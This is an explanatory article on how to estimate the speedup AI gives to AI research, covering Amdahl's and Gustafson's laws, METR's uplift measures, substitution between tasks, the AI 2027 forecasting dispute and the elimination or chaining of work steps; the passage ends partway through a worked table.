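# Task Elimination versus Task Acceleration in Estimates of AI Research Speedup

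## How is a research speedup calculated from the time researchers spend on each task?

An AI research speedup is the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of AI research. At a factor of 2, one year of work with AI produces as much progress as two years without it. The speedup matters because AI research produces better AI, which can speed up the research further. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, found that the leading AI companies already use their own best models to build the next ones. The experts at the workshop did not agree on whether progress would accelerate or level off.

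Because a company can't be run both with and without AI for comparison, a common method estimates the speedup from researchers' working time. An analyst lists the researchers' tasks, notes each task's time share (the fraction of working time it took before the AI tool came into use), estimates how much faster each task goes with AI, and calculates the overall speedup. The method suits task acceleration, which means doing the same task in less human time. It does not account for task elimination, which means reorganising the work so that nobody, human or AI, needs to do the task any more. This omission matters more once a company builds its research around agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input.

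### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, disputed the view that computers could only get much faster by having many processors work side by side. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs did "housekeeping", or data management, which apparently had to be done in a fixed order and could not be split among processors. The housekeeping would take just as long however fast the rest of the program ran. He put the upper limit at five to seven times the speed of sequential processing.

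Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, writes the law out for a program with two parts. If a fraction s of the running time must run step by step, and the remaining fraction p can be spread over N processors, the speedup is 1 / (s + p/N). As N grows, p/N approaches zero and the speedup approaches its limit of 1/s.

The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. A task that took a share p of the time, and now goes a times faster, takes p/a of the original total. Add up what remains of every task and divide 1 by the sum:

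speedup = 1 / (p₁/a₁ + p₂/a₂ + … + pₙ/aₙ)

A task that AI does not help has a = 1 and keeps its whole share of the time. Even if every task that AI helps with took no time, the speedup could not exceed 1 divided by the combined share of the remaining tasks. This limit is the speedup ceiling. If AI does not help with tasks that take up 10% of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times as fast.

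### A project of 100 hours

Suppose a hypothetical project needs 100 researcher-hours. Agents make the coding five times faster and the analysis three times faster, while the other tasks take as long as before.

| Task | Hours before | Times faster with agents | Hours with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing experiments | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Coding | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| Watching runs | 10 | 1 | 10 |
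| Analysis | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Meetings, handoffs and review | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | | 58 |

The project now takes 58 hours, so the speedup is 100/58, or 1.72. The speedup cannot exceed 100/45, or 2.22, because 45 hours go to tasks done without agents. Further improvements in agents therefore soon make little difference. If coding went ten times faster instead of five, the speedup would rise from 1.72 to 1.85. If coding and analysis both went a hundred times faster, it would reach 2.20.

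This calculation gives a fixed-task estimate. It uses the old shares of time spent on each task and assumes that the list and proportions of tasks stay the same. It counts only researchers' hours, so it leaves out limits such as computing power.

The five rows are similar to how people describe the real work. Toner and colleagues cite a small interview-style study that sorted the work into six categories: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communication, and studying other people's work. They also caution that there is too little research or data for a widely accepted picture of what AI research consists of. So the time shares in a real estimate are uncertain even before anyone considers how AI changes them.

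### What the calculation assumes

First, the calculation assumes that the tasks stay the same. Amdahl's own figures, from the paper that gave the law its name, are a reason to doubt this. If he had held the 40% of housekeeping fixed, his limit would have been 1/0.4, or 2.5. He instead put the limit at five to seven because he thought a machine built specially for the purpose might halve the housekeeping, though it would hardly cut it to a third. Halving it gives a limit of 5, and cutting it to a third gives 7.5. Redesigning the "fixed" part of the work thus at least doubled the limit. Amdahl also remarked that it is hard to foresee how anyone will get past a given bottleneck, but that engineers had got past one after another.

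The calculation also assumes that the amount of each task needed per unit of output stays constant. Gustafson challenged this assumption. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and three programs in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work had to run step by step. For these programs, the formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the group reported 1,016 to 1,021. People who get a faster computer rarely run the old problem on it. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, so the problem grows and the running time stays about the same. Gustafson compared that running time with the time one processor would have needed for the larger problem.

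Suppose the researchers on the 100-hour project divide their hours as before but use agents, and produce five times as much code and three times as much analysis. Their total output would have taken 290 hours without agents. Whether the speedup is 1.72 or 2.9 depends on what the additional code and analysis are worth. A fixed-task estimate gives them no value unless every other task grows in proportion.

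Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each unit of research needed a constant amount of code, this would mean eight times as much research. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, rejects that inference because coding is only part of the job. It instead estimates researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total effective output, using the share of time that coding took before AI, which is 50% in one of its cases. Every model it tried put uplift above 2. That result depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, which is a strong assumption about code that agents write.

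A third assumption is that the time shares describe what the work requires, not just how people happen to spend their time. Some of the 15 hours of meetings, handoffs and review may exist only because one person writes the code and another analyses the results. If the research needs just 5 of those hours, the ceiling on the speedup is 100/35, or 2.86, which can't be worked out from a timesheet alone. The shares also depend on when they are measured. Once agents are in use, coding takes 8 hours of 58 and analysis takes 5. Putting those shares into the formula would give a speedup of 1.20 instead of 1.72 for the same project and the same agents.

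Finally, the formula adds up the stages as if each began when the previous one ended, but in practice they overlap. If the researchers in the example watch their runs while they code, the project takes 90 hours. With agents it takes 50, because the 10 hours of watching now outlast the 8 hours of coding. The speedup is 1.80, a little better than before, but the ceiling drops to 2.0 because faster coding no longer shortens the project. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, describes the same pattern in chip design, where producing a candidate design, gathering the evidence to accept it and committing it to hardware overlap in time. Speeding up the first can expose the limits of the other two. Wang argues that agents may even reduce the number of accepted changes by producing more candidates than engineers and test tools can examine. Wang has no measurements to support this, but the formula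 cannot represent the possibility, because it assumes that a faster task never slows down another one.

### Four changes that break the assumptions

Substitution between tasks means spending relatively more effort on work that now takes less time. It makes the fixed-task estimate too low, because researchers who shift their time sensibly get more done than they would by keeping the old proportions. One employee of an AI company told the Georgetown workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have built by himself or than any earlier list of his tasks would have included.

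Eliminating a task also makes the estimate too low. If agents could not speed up that task, eliminating it raises the maximum speedup too.

Merging steps means handing several consecutive steps to an agent as one job, with a human checking only the final result. The estimate is again too low if that check takes less time than the handoffs and smaller checks it replaces.

New work consists of tasks created by the use of agents, such as writing their instructions and checking their output. The old task list omits those hours, so the speedup estimate is too high.

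The errors can be as large as the effect under study. Removing ten hours of handoffs from the example would raise the speedup from 1.72 to 2.08, while adding ten hours of checking would lower it to 1.47. An estimator can't predict from the original time shares which of the two to expect.

### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence follows within months. The scenario's numbers come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which estimates how many times faster AI software would improve once AI reached each of four milestones: 5 times with a "superhuman coder", 25 with a "superhuman AI researcher", 250 with a "superintelligent AI researcher" and 2,000 with full superintelligence. On its median figures, getting from the first milestone to the last would take humans working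 alone on fixed hardware more than a century, but about a year with the speedups.

Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, objected that speedups of this size are possible only if nearly every detail of the work speeds up. Besides designing and running experiments, people collect and clean data, devise evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of those activities will be harder to automate than others. He wrote that Amdahl's law often starts to limit progress at speedups as small as 2. In the 100-hour project, a speedup of 25 is possible only if the tasks that AI doesn't accelerate take up at most 4 of the original 100 hours. The limit is 24 minutes for a speedup of 250 and 3 minutes for 2,000.

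Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the usual objection that if a task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up, research can go at most ten times faster. For example, an AI might be excellent at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. The formula gives a maximum speedup of 2. But if the chosen experiments are informative enough, progress can more than double even though nobody carries out an experiment any faster. Similarly, if better choices made each 100-hour project worth two of the old ones, 58 hours would achieve what used to take 200, a speedup of 3.45, which exceeds the supposed maximum of 2.22.

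This is a sound reply to the claim that time shares prove a ceiling, since they prove one only if the value of the output stays the same. It is weaker support for a multiplier of 25 or 250. Newman answered that research is not simply a product of two factors that can make up for each other, and that good judgment about experiments will probably arrive well after skill in carrying them out. Kokotajlo and Lifland base their claim that such judgment can improve a great deal partly on a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company staffed entirely with its best researchers would go 6.25 times faster than one staffed with its median researchers. A survey of eight friends is weak support for a forecast, and in December 2025 the two added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

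Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for the superhuman coder is more informative, because there they accept the bottleneck argument. They suppose that coding becomes about a hundred times faster but research as a whole only about five times faster, since people still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. A fixed-task estimate would be even lower. If coding became a hundred times faster and nothing else changed, the 100-hour project would speed up by a factor of 1.66, or 1.98 if watching runs also became a hundred times faster. Their multiplier of 5 comes mostly from changes in how the company works: it can put all its computing power into the most urgent project, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before a run wastes a night. These estimates are also guesses, but they rightly account for reorganisation, which a list of time shares leaves out.

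In one example from the comments under Newman's post, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI is of little use in ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the speedup cannot exceed 100. A commenter pointed out that the forecast's AI researchers work thirty times faster than people by definition. Even where they are no better than a human, they finish in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. The same commenter still thought the multipliers in *AI 2027* were too high. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the general point that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill, so an AI that leaves a bottleneck in place has not reached the milestone.

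Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, where he wrote that he had misread the milestones and should withdraw the claim that Amdahl's law limits progress once AI reaches them. He added that such broad milestones might take longer to reach, and he still doubted that such large speedups were possible with a roughly fixed supply of computing power, data and human experts.

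His concession covers only AI that can do everything a researcher does. For agents that are excellent at coding, decent at analysis and little help in a meeting, the strength of the bottleneck argument still depends on the list of tasks. Newman therefore asked for someone to write down everything that goes into producing a new model. Lifland replied that he had spent time on such a list and had not found it a great use of time compared with thinking at a higher level. There was still no such list when the report on the Georgetown workshop, which Newman helped to draft, came out in January 2026.

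## How does the estimate change when researchers shift their time toward what agents do well?

Even a complete list of the work behind a new model would describe how people spent their time before agents. Once agents make some of that work faster, researchers do more of it. Someone who can have an experiment coded in an hour instead of a day runs more experiments, and may also build a tool that she wouldn't have bothered with before. Both are substitution between tasks, but they distort estimates in opposite directions. A fixed-task estimate is too low because it misses the progress from the additional experiments. Counting all the hours the tool would have taken to build without agents can make an estimate too high, since the tool may contribute very little.

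### Three ways to measure the gain

In a May 2026 note, METR defined three measures to separate the two effects. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could complete their pre-AI work with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer people's current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how many times more value people produce with AI than without it in the same working time.

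A fixed-task estimate gives the uplift on old tasks, which was 1.72 in the 100-hour project. The pace of research depends on uplift in value. METR argues that, under some simplifying assumptions, uplift in value lies between the other two:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR's first example is a software engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Each document or pull request takes her an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, and she still spends four hours on each kind of work. Her old output was four documents and four pull requests. With AI, that would take six hours instead of eight, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. Her new output is four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours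 without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, a gain of 50%.

The value of a day's work rises by between 33% and 50%, depending on how well extra pull requests can make up for missing documents. For illustration, METR sets this value at the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which gives a gain of 41%.

The second example uses the same rule for value, but AI makes a much bigger difference. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

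| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per pull request, without and with AI | 1 and 0.5 | 5 and 1 |
| A day's output before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| A day's output with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Gain on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Gain in value | 41% | 124% |
| Gain on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

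In the first example, the choice of measure hardly matters. In the second, a fixed-task estimate is about half the real gain, and asking the engineer how long today's work would have taken without AI gives an answer that is much too high.

### The argument from price indices

The inequality comes from an old problem in economics. To find out how much a rise in prices costs a household, a statistician can price the goods the household used to buy or the goods it buys now. Using the old goods overstates the cost, because the household has switched away from whatever became expensive, while using the new goods understates it. METR credits the result to the economist A. A. Konüs, who published it in 1924. In METR's version, the price of a task is the time it takes, and AI lowers some of the prices.

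The engineer's gain must be between 33% and 50%. With AI she could keep her old proportions and produce 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests in a day, a third more of each. If she prefers another mix, it must be worth at least as much, so her gain is at least 33%. Dividing her new output of 4 documents and 8 pull requests by 1.5 gives 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, which would have taken exactly eight hours before AI. She could have produced that mix then but chose four of each, so four of each was worth at least as much. Her new output is therefore worth at most 1.5 times her old output.

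Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the general case in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note. Their two main assumptions are that people divide their time to produce the most value and that doing twice as much of everything yields twice the value.

Real researchers may not meet the first assumption, and then the order can reverse. METR points out that people divide their time according to the uplift they perceive, which may be wrong. They may also spend time on agents today to be good at using them next year, and companies find it hard to reward exactly what they value. Suppose the engineer in the first example wrongly believes that AI helps with documents, and moves to seven hours of documents and one of pull requests. She now produces seven documents and two pull requests, which would have taken nine hours without AI. Her gain on new tasks is 12.5%, less than the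 33% on old tasks, and by METR's rule the value of her day falls by 6%. Such mistakes are plausible, since in an early-2025 study that METR (2026) cites in its survey of technical workers, people overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points.

METR also cautions that there is no standard way to divide a working day into tasks, and that different divisions can produce different uplift estimates for the same day.

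### How readily one task replaces another

To get one number instead of a range, an analyst has to state how readily one kind of work can replace another. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the time a task takes falls by 1% relative to other tasks, people do about σ% more of it relative to the others. At σ = 0, they keep doing tasks in the same proportions, however much faster one becomes. At σ = 1, they do more of the faster task but spend the same share of their time on it. Above 1, its share of their time grows.

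Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the formula for two tasks, one of which AI speeds up. For a longer list, where task i took a share pᵢ of the time before AI and now goes aᵢ times faster, the uplift in value U is:

U = [p₁a₁^(σ−1) + p₂a₂^(σ−1) + … + pₙaₙ^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, both exponents in the formula are −1. Each term is then p/a, and U is 1 divided by the sum of the terms, which is Amdahl's law. So the fixed-task estimate is the special case in which researchers cannot replace any amount of one task with more of another.

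The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches a₁^p₁ × a₂^p₂ × … × aₙ^pₙ. In the 100-hour project, coding took 40% of the time and AI makes it five times faster, while analysis took 15% and AI makes it three times faster, so the uplift in value is 5^0.40 × 3^0.15, or about 2.24. As σ grows further, researchers move all their time to whatever AI speeds up most, and the uplift approaches 5.

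| σ | Hours of coding in every 100 | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 1.95 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 40 | 2.24 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 69 | 2.90 | 4.07 |
| 5 | 95 | 4.03 | 4.90 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The uplift on old tasks is 1.72 in every row, and the agents are the same throughout. The rows differ only in how well extra code can make up for less of everything else.

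In the σ = 0.5 row, researchers produce about three times as much code as before and do 40% more choosing and designing of experiments. At σ = 1, they produce five times the code and do the same amount of design as before. At σ = 2, they produce nearly nine times the code and do only about a third as much design, yet still get more research done than if they had kept the old balance. That last result is hard to believe for a research project as a whole. For tasks this broad, a σ between 0 and somewhat above 1 seems more likely, which puts the uplift between 1.72 and perhaps 2.4. Comparing time shares before and after agents arrive can narrow the range.

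The elasticity also determines whether the speedup has a ceiling. If coding and analysis took no time and σ were below 1, their terms in the formula would disappear and the uplift would stop at 0.45^(1/(σ−1)), where 0.45 is the share of time that agents don't help with. This ceiling is 2.22 at σ = 0 and 4.94 at σ = 0.5, and there is no ceiling at σ = 1 or above. If agents did coding and analysis a hundred times faster, the uplift would be 2.20 at σ = 0, 3.92 at σ = 0.5 and 12.6 at σ = 1. The bottleneck argument against very large speedups therefore depends as much on σ as on time shares.

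When an improvement is small, the estimate depends little on how researchers shift their time. In Cunningham's calculations, making a task that takes half the working day go 1.1 times faster raises output by 4.8 to 5.0% for any σ from 0 to 2. This is an instance of Hulten's theorem, which states that the percentage gain from a small improvement equals the share of time it affects multiplied by the size of the improvement. Economists often extend the theorem to large improvements by multiplying each task's share of time by the logarithm of its speedup and adding the results. This method assumes σ = 1, as Cunningham and Whitfill's demand-curve version of the calculation shows.

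When AI makes a task much faster, the estimated gain depends heavily on σ and on whether the time shares were measured before or after AI arrived. Suppose AI makes a task five times faster and the task takes 10% of working time. If the 10% was measured before AI arrived, Cunningham calculates a gain of 8.7% at σ = 0, 17.5% at σ = 1 and 40% at σ = 2. If it was measured afterward, the gain is 40% at σ = 0, 17.5% at σ = 1 and 8.7% at σ = 2.

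Using a single elasticity, σ, is a simplification. Cunningham imagines an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts gold's price by 99%. If gold were only slightly cheaper, nobody would use it in place of steel, but at a low enough price people would make many things out of it. Work habits can likewise stay the same until an agent becomes good enough, then change suddenly and by a lot. For large time savings, Cunningham prefers to trace how much of a task people do as the time it takes falls, rather than rely on one elasticity.

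### Gustafson's fixed running time

Gustafson's reply to Amdahl, that people with a faster machine run bigger problems, is the same argument in computing. If s′ and p′ are the shares of time that the parallel machine spends on step-by-step work and on parallel work, and N is the number of processors, then:

scaled speedup = s′ + p′N

The formula measures uplift on new tasks. The same calculation for the 100-hour project, with hours divided as before, gives the familiar 2.9.

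Much of the apparent conflict between Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws comes from measuring the time shares on different numbers of processors. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, a later technical note, considers a run on ten processors that spends 60% of its time on sequential work and 40% on parallel work. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.6 and Gustafson's gives 4.6. But the shares in Amdahl's formula should be those for a run on one processor. The parallel part would then take ten times as long, so the sequential part would be only 13% of the total, and Amdahl's formula would also give 4.6.

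Only the point about behaviour still stands from Gustafson's objection, and it applies equally to researchers. But his measure does not show what the additional work is worth. A simulation with a thousand times as much computation is rarely a thousand times as useful, so a speedup of 1,020 is an upper limit on the gain in value if Konüs's conditions hold.

### Work that was only worth doing at the old speeds

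Some of the slow work on an old timesheet was worth doing only because everything else was slow too. When an experiment takes a week to code, it makes sense for researchers to spend two days arguing about which one to run. If an agent can code it in an afternoon, they can run three rough versions and look at the results instead. The two days of argument therefore don't limit the new pace, even though they took up a real share of the old working time.

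How far researchers can shift their time toward what agents do well depends on the task. Ten mediocre experiments can replace one well-chosen experiment when the question is which of ten settings works best, but not when nobody has thought of the right question. Old timesheets don't distinguish these cases, because both are recorded as hours of "experimental design."

Even when a slow task is necessary, researchers can use the time that agents free up to do it better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she spends more time on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on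 scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours on each of five tasks, and the quality of her work on each is proportional to the time she spends. An agent then takes over one task and does it as well as she did. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 1/0.8, or 1.25. But she now has 25 hours for each of the other four tasks and does each 1.25 times as well. These improvements multiply, so the result is 2.44 times as good. If quality grows only with the square root of time, the factor is 1.56, still well above 1.25.

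This result also exceeds the uplift on new tasks, which is 1.2 because the new work would take 120 hours without the agent instead of 100. METR's upper limit fails here because quality compounds, so doubling the time on everything would more than double the value. Uplift on new tasks is therefore a safe upper limit only for work where output grows in proportion to time. Research may well not be like that, since one excellent experiment can be worth more than two decent ones.

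The focus mechanism assumes that people move their time to the work that matters most. Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues (2026) tested this at a large Latin American bank in a preliminary paper, *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm*. A mobile app automated routine transactions and raised output per worker by roughly 20%, but staff kept concentrating on routine work. They moved to more complex tasks, such as lending to small businesses, only after the bank redefined their roles and changed how it judged their performance, and long-serving staff moved more slowly. AI researchers have more freedom to choose their work than bank staff do. Still, if a company keeps rewarding merged code, its engineers have a reason to spend the time they save on merging more code, even when other work would help the research more.

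### Cadillac tasks

Substitution can also make an estimate too high. METR calls work a "Cadillac task" when people do it only because AI has made it quick, and it adds much less value than the time savings suggest. The name comes from Cunningham's draft, which compares this to a Cadillac suddenly costing the same as a Toyota. A buyer who switches to the Cadillac gets a better car but has not saved its old price, because he would never have paid it.

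Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours, a speedup of roughly 100. Counting the rest of his day, he seems to do 16 hours of work in 8, an uplift on new tasks of about 2. But before ChatGPT, he would not have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews. We can infer from his choices only that the reviews are worth at least five minutes of his other work and at most eight hours of it. His uplift in value could therefore be between about 1 and 2, and the new-task measure gives the top of that range.

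Cunningham and Whitfill show that the overstatement has no upper limit. If people did almost none of a task before AI and do a great deal of it now, the time saved at today's volume can exceed the gain in value by any factor. One of the two began building personal apps with the coding agent Claude Code once the underlying model could produce a working app in one go. Earlier tools were not capable enough to make this worth the effort. Work that would have taken him months now takes minutes, but he had written essentially no personal software before, which suggests that it was worth little to him relative to the time it would have taken.

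METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives a first indication of how common it is for people to do tasks they would not have done without AI. It used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the work in 5,305 Claude Code sessions, which seven METR staff ran in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven. One of them reviewed eight of their own pull requests and judged that 3.5 would not have happened without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. In an internal Anthropic survey, respondents said that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it.

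One person's judgment of eight pull requests can't support a general rate, but it helps show the size of the problem. If the optional 47% had been worth nothing, a time-savings factor of 4 would fall to 2.1, which is a large correction but still leaves a gain. The same analysis covers only the hours people spent with the agent. Someone who codes with Claude Code for four hours at a factor of 4 and spends another four in meetings has an overall factor of 2.5.

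Cadillac tasks also complicate experiments. In an update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) reported that some developers had picked different types of tasks because they had agents, so differences in time might not match differences in value. Workers seem to notice this gap when asked about it directly. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times.

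### Substitution inside a category

Using only time shares from before AI does not avoid Cadillac tasks if the categories are broad, because people can also change what they do within one category.

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025), published by Anthropic, is the best-known example and covers the whole US economy. Tamkin and McCrory sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional alone and how long it took with AI. The estimates averaged about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%, a fivefold speedup.

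They then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and the tasks in each. Claude also estimated the share of working time each task takes, such as the 23% that programmers spend writing and maintaining code. They used Hulten's theorem to calculate that current models could raise US labour productivity by 1.8% a year if the whole economy adopted them over ten years.

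In METR's restatement of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and those tasks go five times faster, so the gain is 0.11 × ln 5, or around 17%. The logarithm comes from assuming σ = 1. If tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, the same inputs would give a gain of only about 10%.

METR thinks the result is probably too high, even though the 11% comes from the old distribution of tasks, which might suggest the result is too low. The fivefold speedup describes the particular requests that people bring to Claude, but the calculation applies it to everything in the matching category. For example, the category that includes translating a paragraph into French also includes translating legal documents and scientific works. People may translate a paragraph five times faster with Claude without translating contracts five times faster. If they spend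 the same total time on translation but shift toward short, easy requests, the measured speedup can be very high while the gain in value is very small. People also choose to use Claude where they expect it to help most, which raises the measured speedup further.

The estimate therefore combines old time shares with speedups from new tasks, and METR's inequality does not establish whether such an estimate is above or below the true gain. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues discuss upper and lower bounds for other elasticities in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, but METR notes that they still apply one speedup to each whole category. Changing the elasticity of substitution between categories (σ) does not correct for substitution within them.

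The same mistake is easy to make with the 100-hour project. Suppose only half of the 40 hours of coding was work that agents do five times faster, and the other half, such as tracking down faults in a long training run, goes no faster. The researchers naturally use agents for the first half, so a study of their agent sessions finds a speedup of 5. Applying that speedup to all 40 hours gives the estimate of 1.72. But with agents, the old coding work would take 24 hours and the whole old project would take 74 hours, so the true uplift on old tasks is 1.35. A fixed-task estimate is a lower limit on the gain in value only if its speedups are accurate for the old work.

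Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge several of these problems. They note that users probably bring Claude the tasks it does best, and that the conversations don't show the time people later spend checking and improving the output. Their other main caveat would raise the estimate. They write that individual firms have historically made their largest productivity gains by reorganising their operations around a new technology, and their model can't predict how companies will do that.

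## What happens to the speedup when steps are removed or merged?

Reorganising the work changes the list of tasks, whereas shifting researchers' time between tasks leaves it the same. Some steps stop happening, and others still happen but no longer take anyone's time. Either change can raise the speedup above the ceiling.

### Adding eliminated steps to the formula

Amdahl's law needs two extra terms to cover a changing list. Let A be the share of the old working time that remains after agents have made tasks faster, so that a fixed-task estimate is 1/A. Let e be the part of A that belongs to steps nobody does any more, and let n be the time that new tasks take, also as a share of the old total. Then:

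speedup = 1 / (A − e + n)

This extension is simple bookkeeping made up for this explanation, not a published law. Like the original formula, it counts only researchers' hours and assumes the output is worth as much as before.

With agents, the 100-hour project takes 58 hours, so A is 0.58. Suppose the team switches to runs so short that nobody needs to watch them, which saves 10 hours. Each researcher also takes an experiment from start to finish with agents, so 10 of the 15 hours of meetings and handoffs become unnecessary. The project now takes 38 hours and the speedup is 2.63, above the old ceiling of 2.22. The ceiling rises to 4, because only 25 hours now go to tasks that agents don't help with. Twenty hours of new work would cancel the gain from these changes.

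The value of e depends on how long a step takes now, not how long it used to take. Agents have cut coding from 40 hours to 8, so eliminating it would raise the speedup only from 1.72 to 2.00. Watching runs never took more than 10 hours, but eliminating it would raise the speedup to 2.08. The steps most worth eliminating are therefore often the slow human ones that set the ceiling. An analyst who subtracted coding's original 40 hours from the remaining 58 would get a speedup of 5.6, which is too high because it counts twice the 32 hours that agents already saved.

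Overlooking an eliminated step also matters more as the rest of the work gets faster. The table shows the effect of removing the same 10 hours from projects that agents have sped up by different amounts.

| Hours left after acceleration | Fixed-task estimate | Speedup if 10 of those hours disappear | Gain the estimate misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 1.72 | 2.08 | 21% |
| 45 | 2.22 | 2.86 | 29% |
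| 30 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 50% |
| 20 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 12 | 8.33 | 50.0 | 500% |

An error that is tolerable in an estimate for today's partly automated work can thus make a forecast about AI that does nearly everything badly wrong. New work also has a large effect when few hours remain, but it lowers the speedup. With 12 hours left, adding 10 hours of new work would cut the speedup from 8.33 to 4.55.

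### What makes a step removable

A step can be removed if it only served a person or another step that is no longer part of the work. A researcher who passes an experiment to a colleague has to explain what the code does and which settings failed. If she finishes the experiment herself with an agent, nobody needs the explanation. Similarly, a design document may exist only so that someone else can write the code, and a weekly status report may add nothing once a manager can look up the state of every run.

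Waiting for a busy colleague is another candidate for removal, but it belongs in the formula only if it uses up a researcher's hours. If she does other work while she waits, removing the wait lets the project finish sooner but doesn't reduce the hours she spends on it.

One can judge whether a step can be removed without losing anything useful by asking who uses its output. If a meeting is also where people notice bad ideas, cutting it removes that check. Nobody can yet say how many hours of AI research go to steps that could be removed without such a loss.

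Handoffs are the best-studied candidate. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of how a firm divides work between people and AI. In this model, a handoff takes time because the recipient has to learn what the previous person did and why. Half-finished work is harder to pass on than a finished design.

One of their examples has three tasks that take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. Handing off the work takes 3 units after the first task and 0.5 after the second, so three specialists need 8.5 units in total. If one person does the first two tasks, the total falls to 5.5, a speedup of 1.55 without any task going faster. But the wage bill falls only from 18.5 to 18, because the firm has to pay that person for both sets of skills the whole time. A firm that looks at costs therefore has little reason to remove the first handoff, even though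 it takes up more than a third of the total time.

Agents could change that balance either way. If checking an agent's work takes less skill than doing it, broad jobs become cheaper. But agents can also summarise and document work, which makes handoffs easier, so a firm might choose to have more of them. Demirer and colleagues do not predict which effect will be larger.

A redesign can also replace old work with a similar amount of new work. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, asked a language model to redesign 10,000 roles in the UK Civil Service. Its proposals would cut administration from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, but raise assurance, which includes reviewing AI output, from 8.7% to 14.5%. For 80 whole teams, it proposed merging overlapping roles, which would reduce the number of distinct roles by 17.7% and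 headcount by 6.4%. The Civil Service has not carried out the model's proposals, but they suggest that an estimator shouldn't assume a large e just because a company is reorganising.

### Merging steps into a chain

A step can also stop taking up a person's time even though an agent still does it. Demirer and colleagues use the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She could have an agent do the middle three steps and check its work after each one. Or she could ask the agent for a report, let it fetch the data and do the analysis itself, and check only the report. They call such a sequence of steps a chain.

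In their model, a step takes a fixed time by hand. With AI, a person spends time t on instructing the agent and checking one attempt, which succeeds with probability q. The agent tries until it succeeds, which takes 1/q attempts on average, so:

time for one step = t / q

A chain needs only the check on its last step, but every step in it has to succeed:

time for a chain = t of the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

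Lengthening a chain therefore saves checks but makes each attempt more likely to fail. The paper's main example has three steps, and the last column below shows how long each would take with AI on its own.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one attempt | Chance of success | Time with AI, on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

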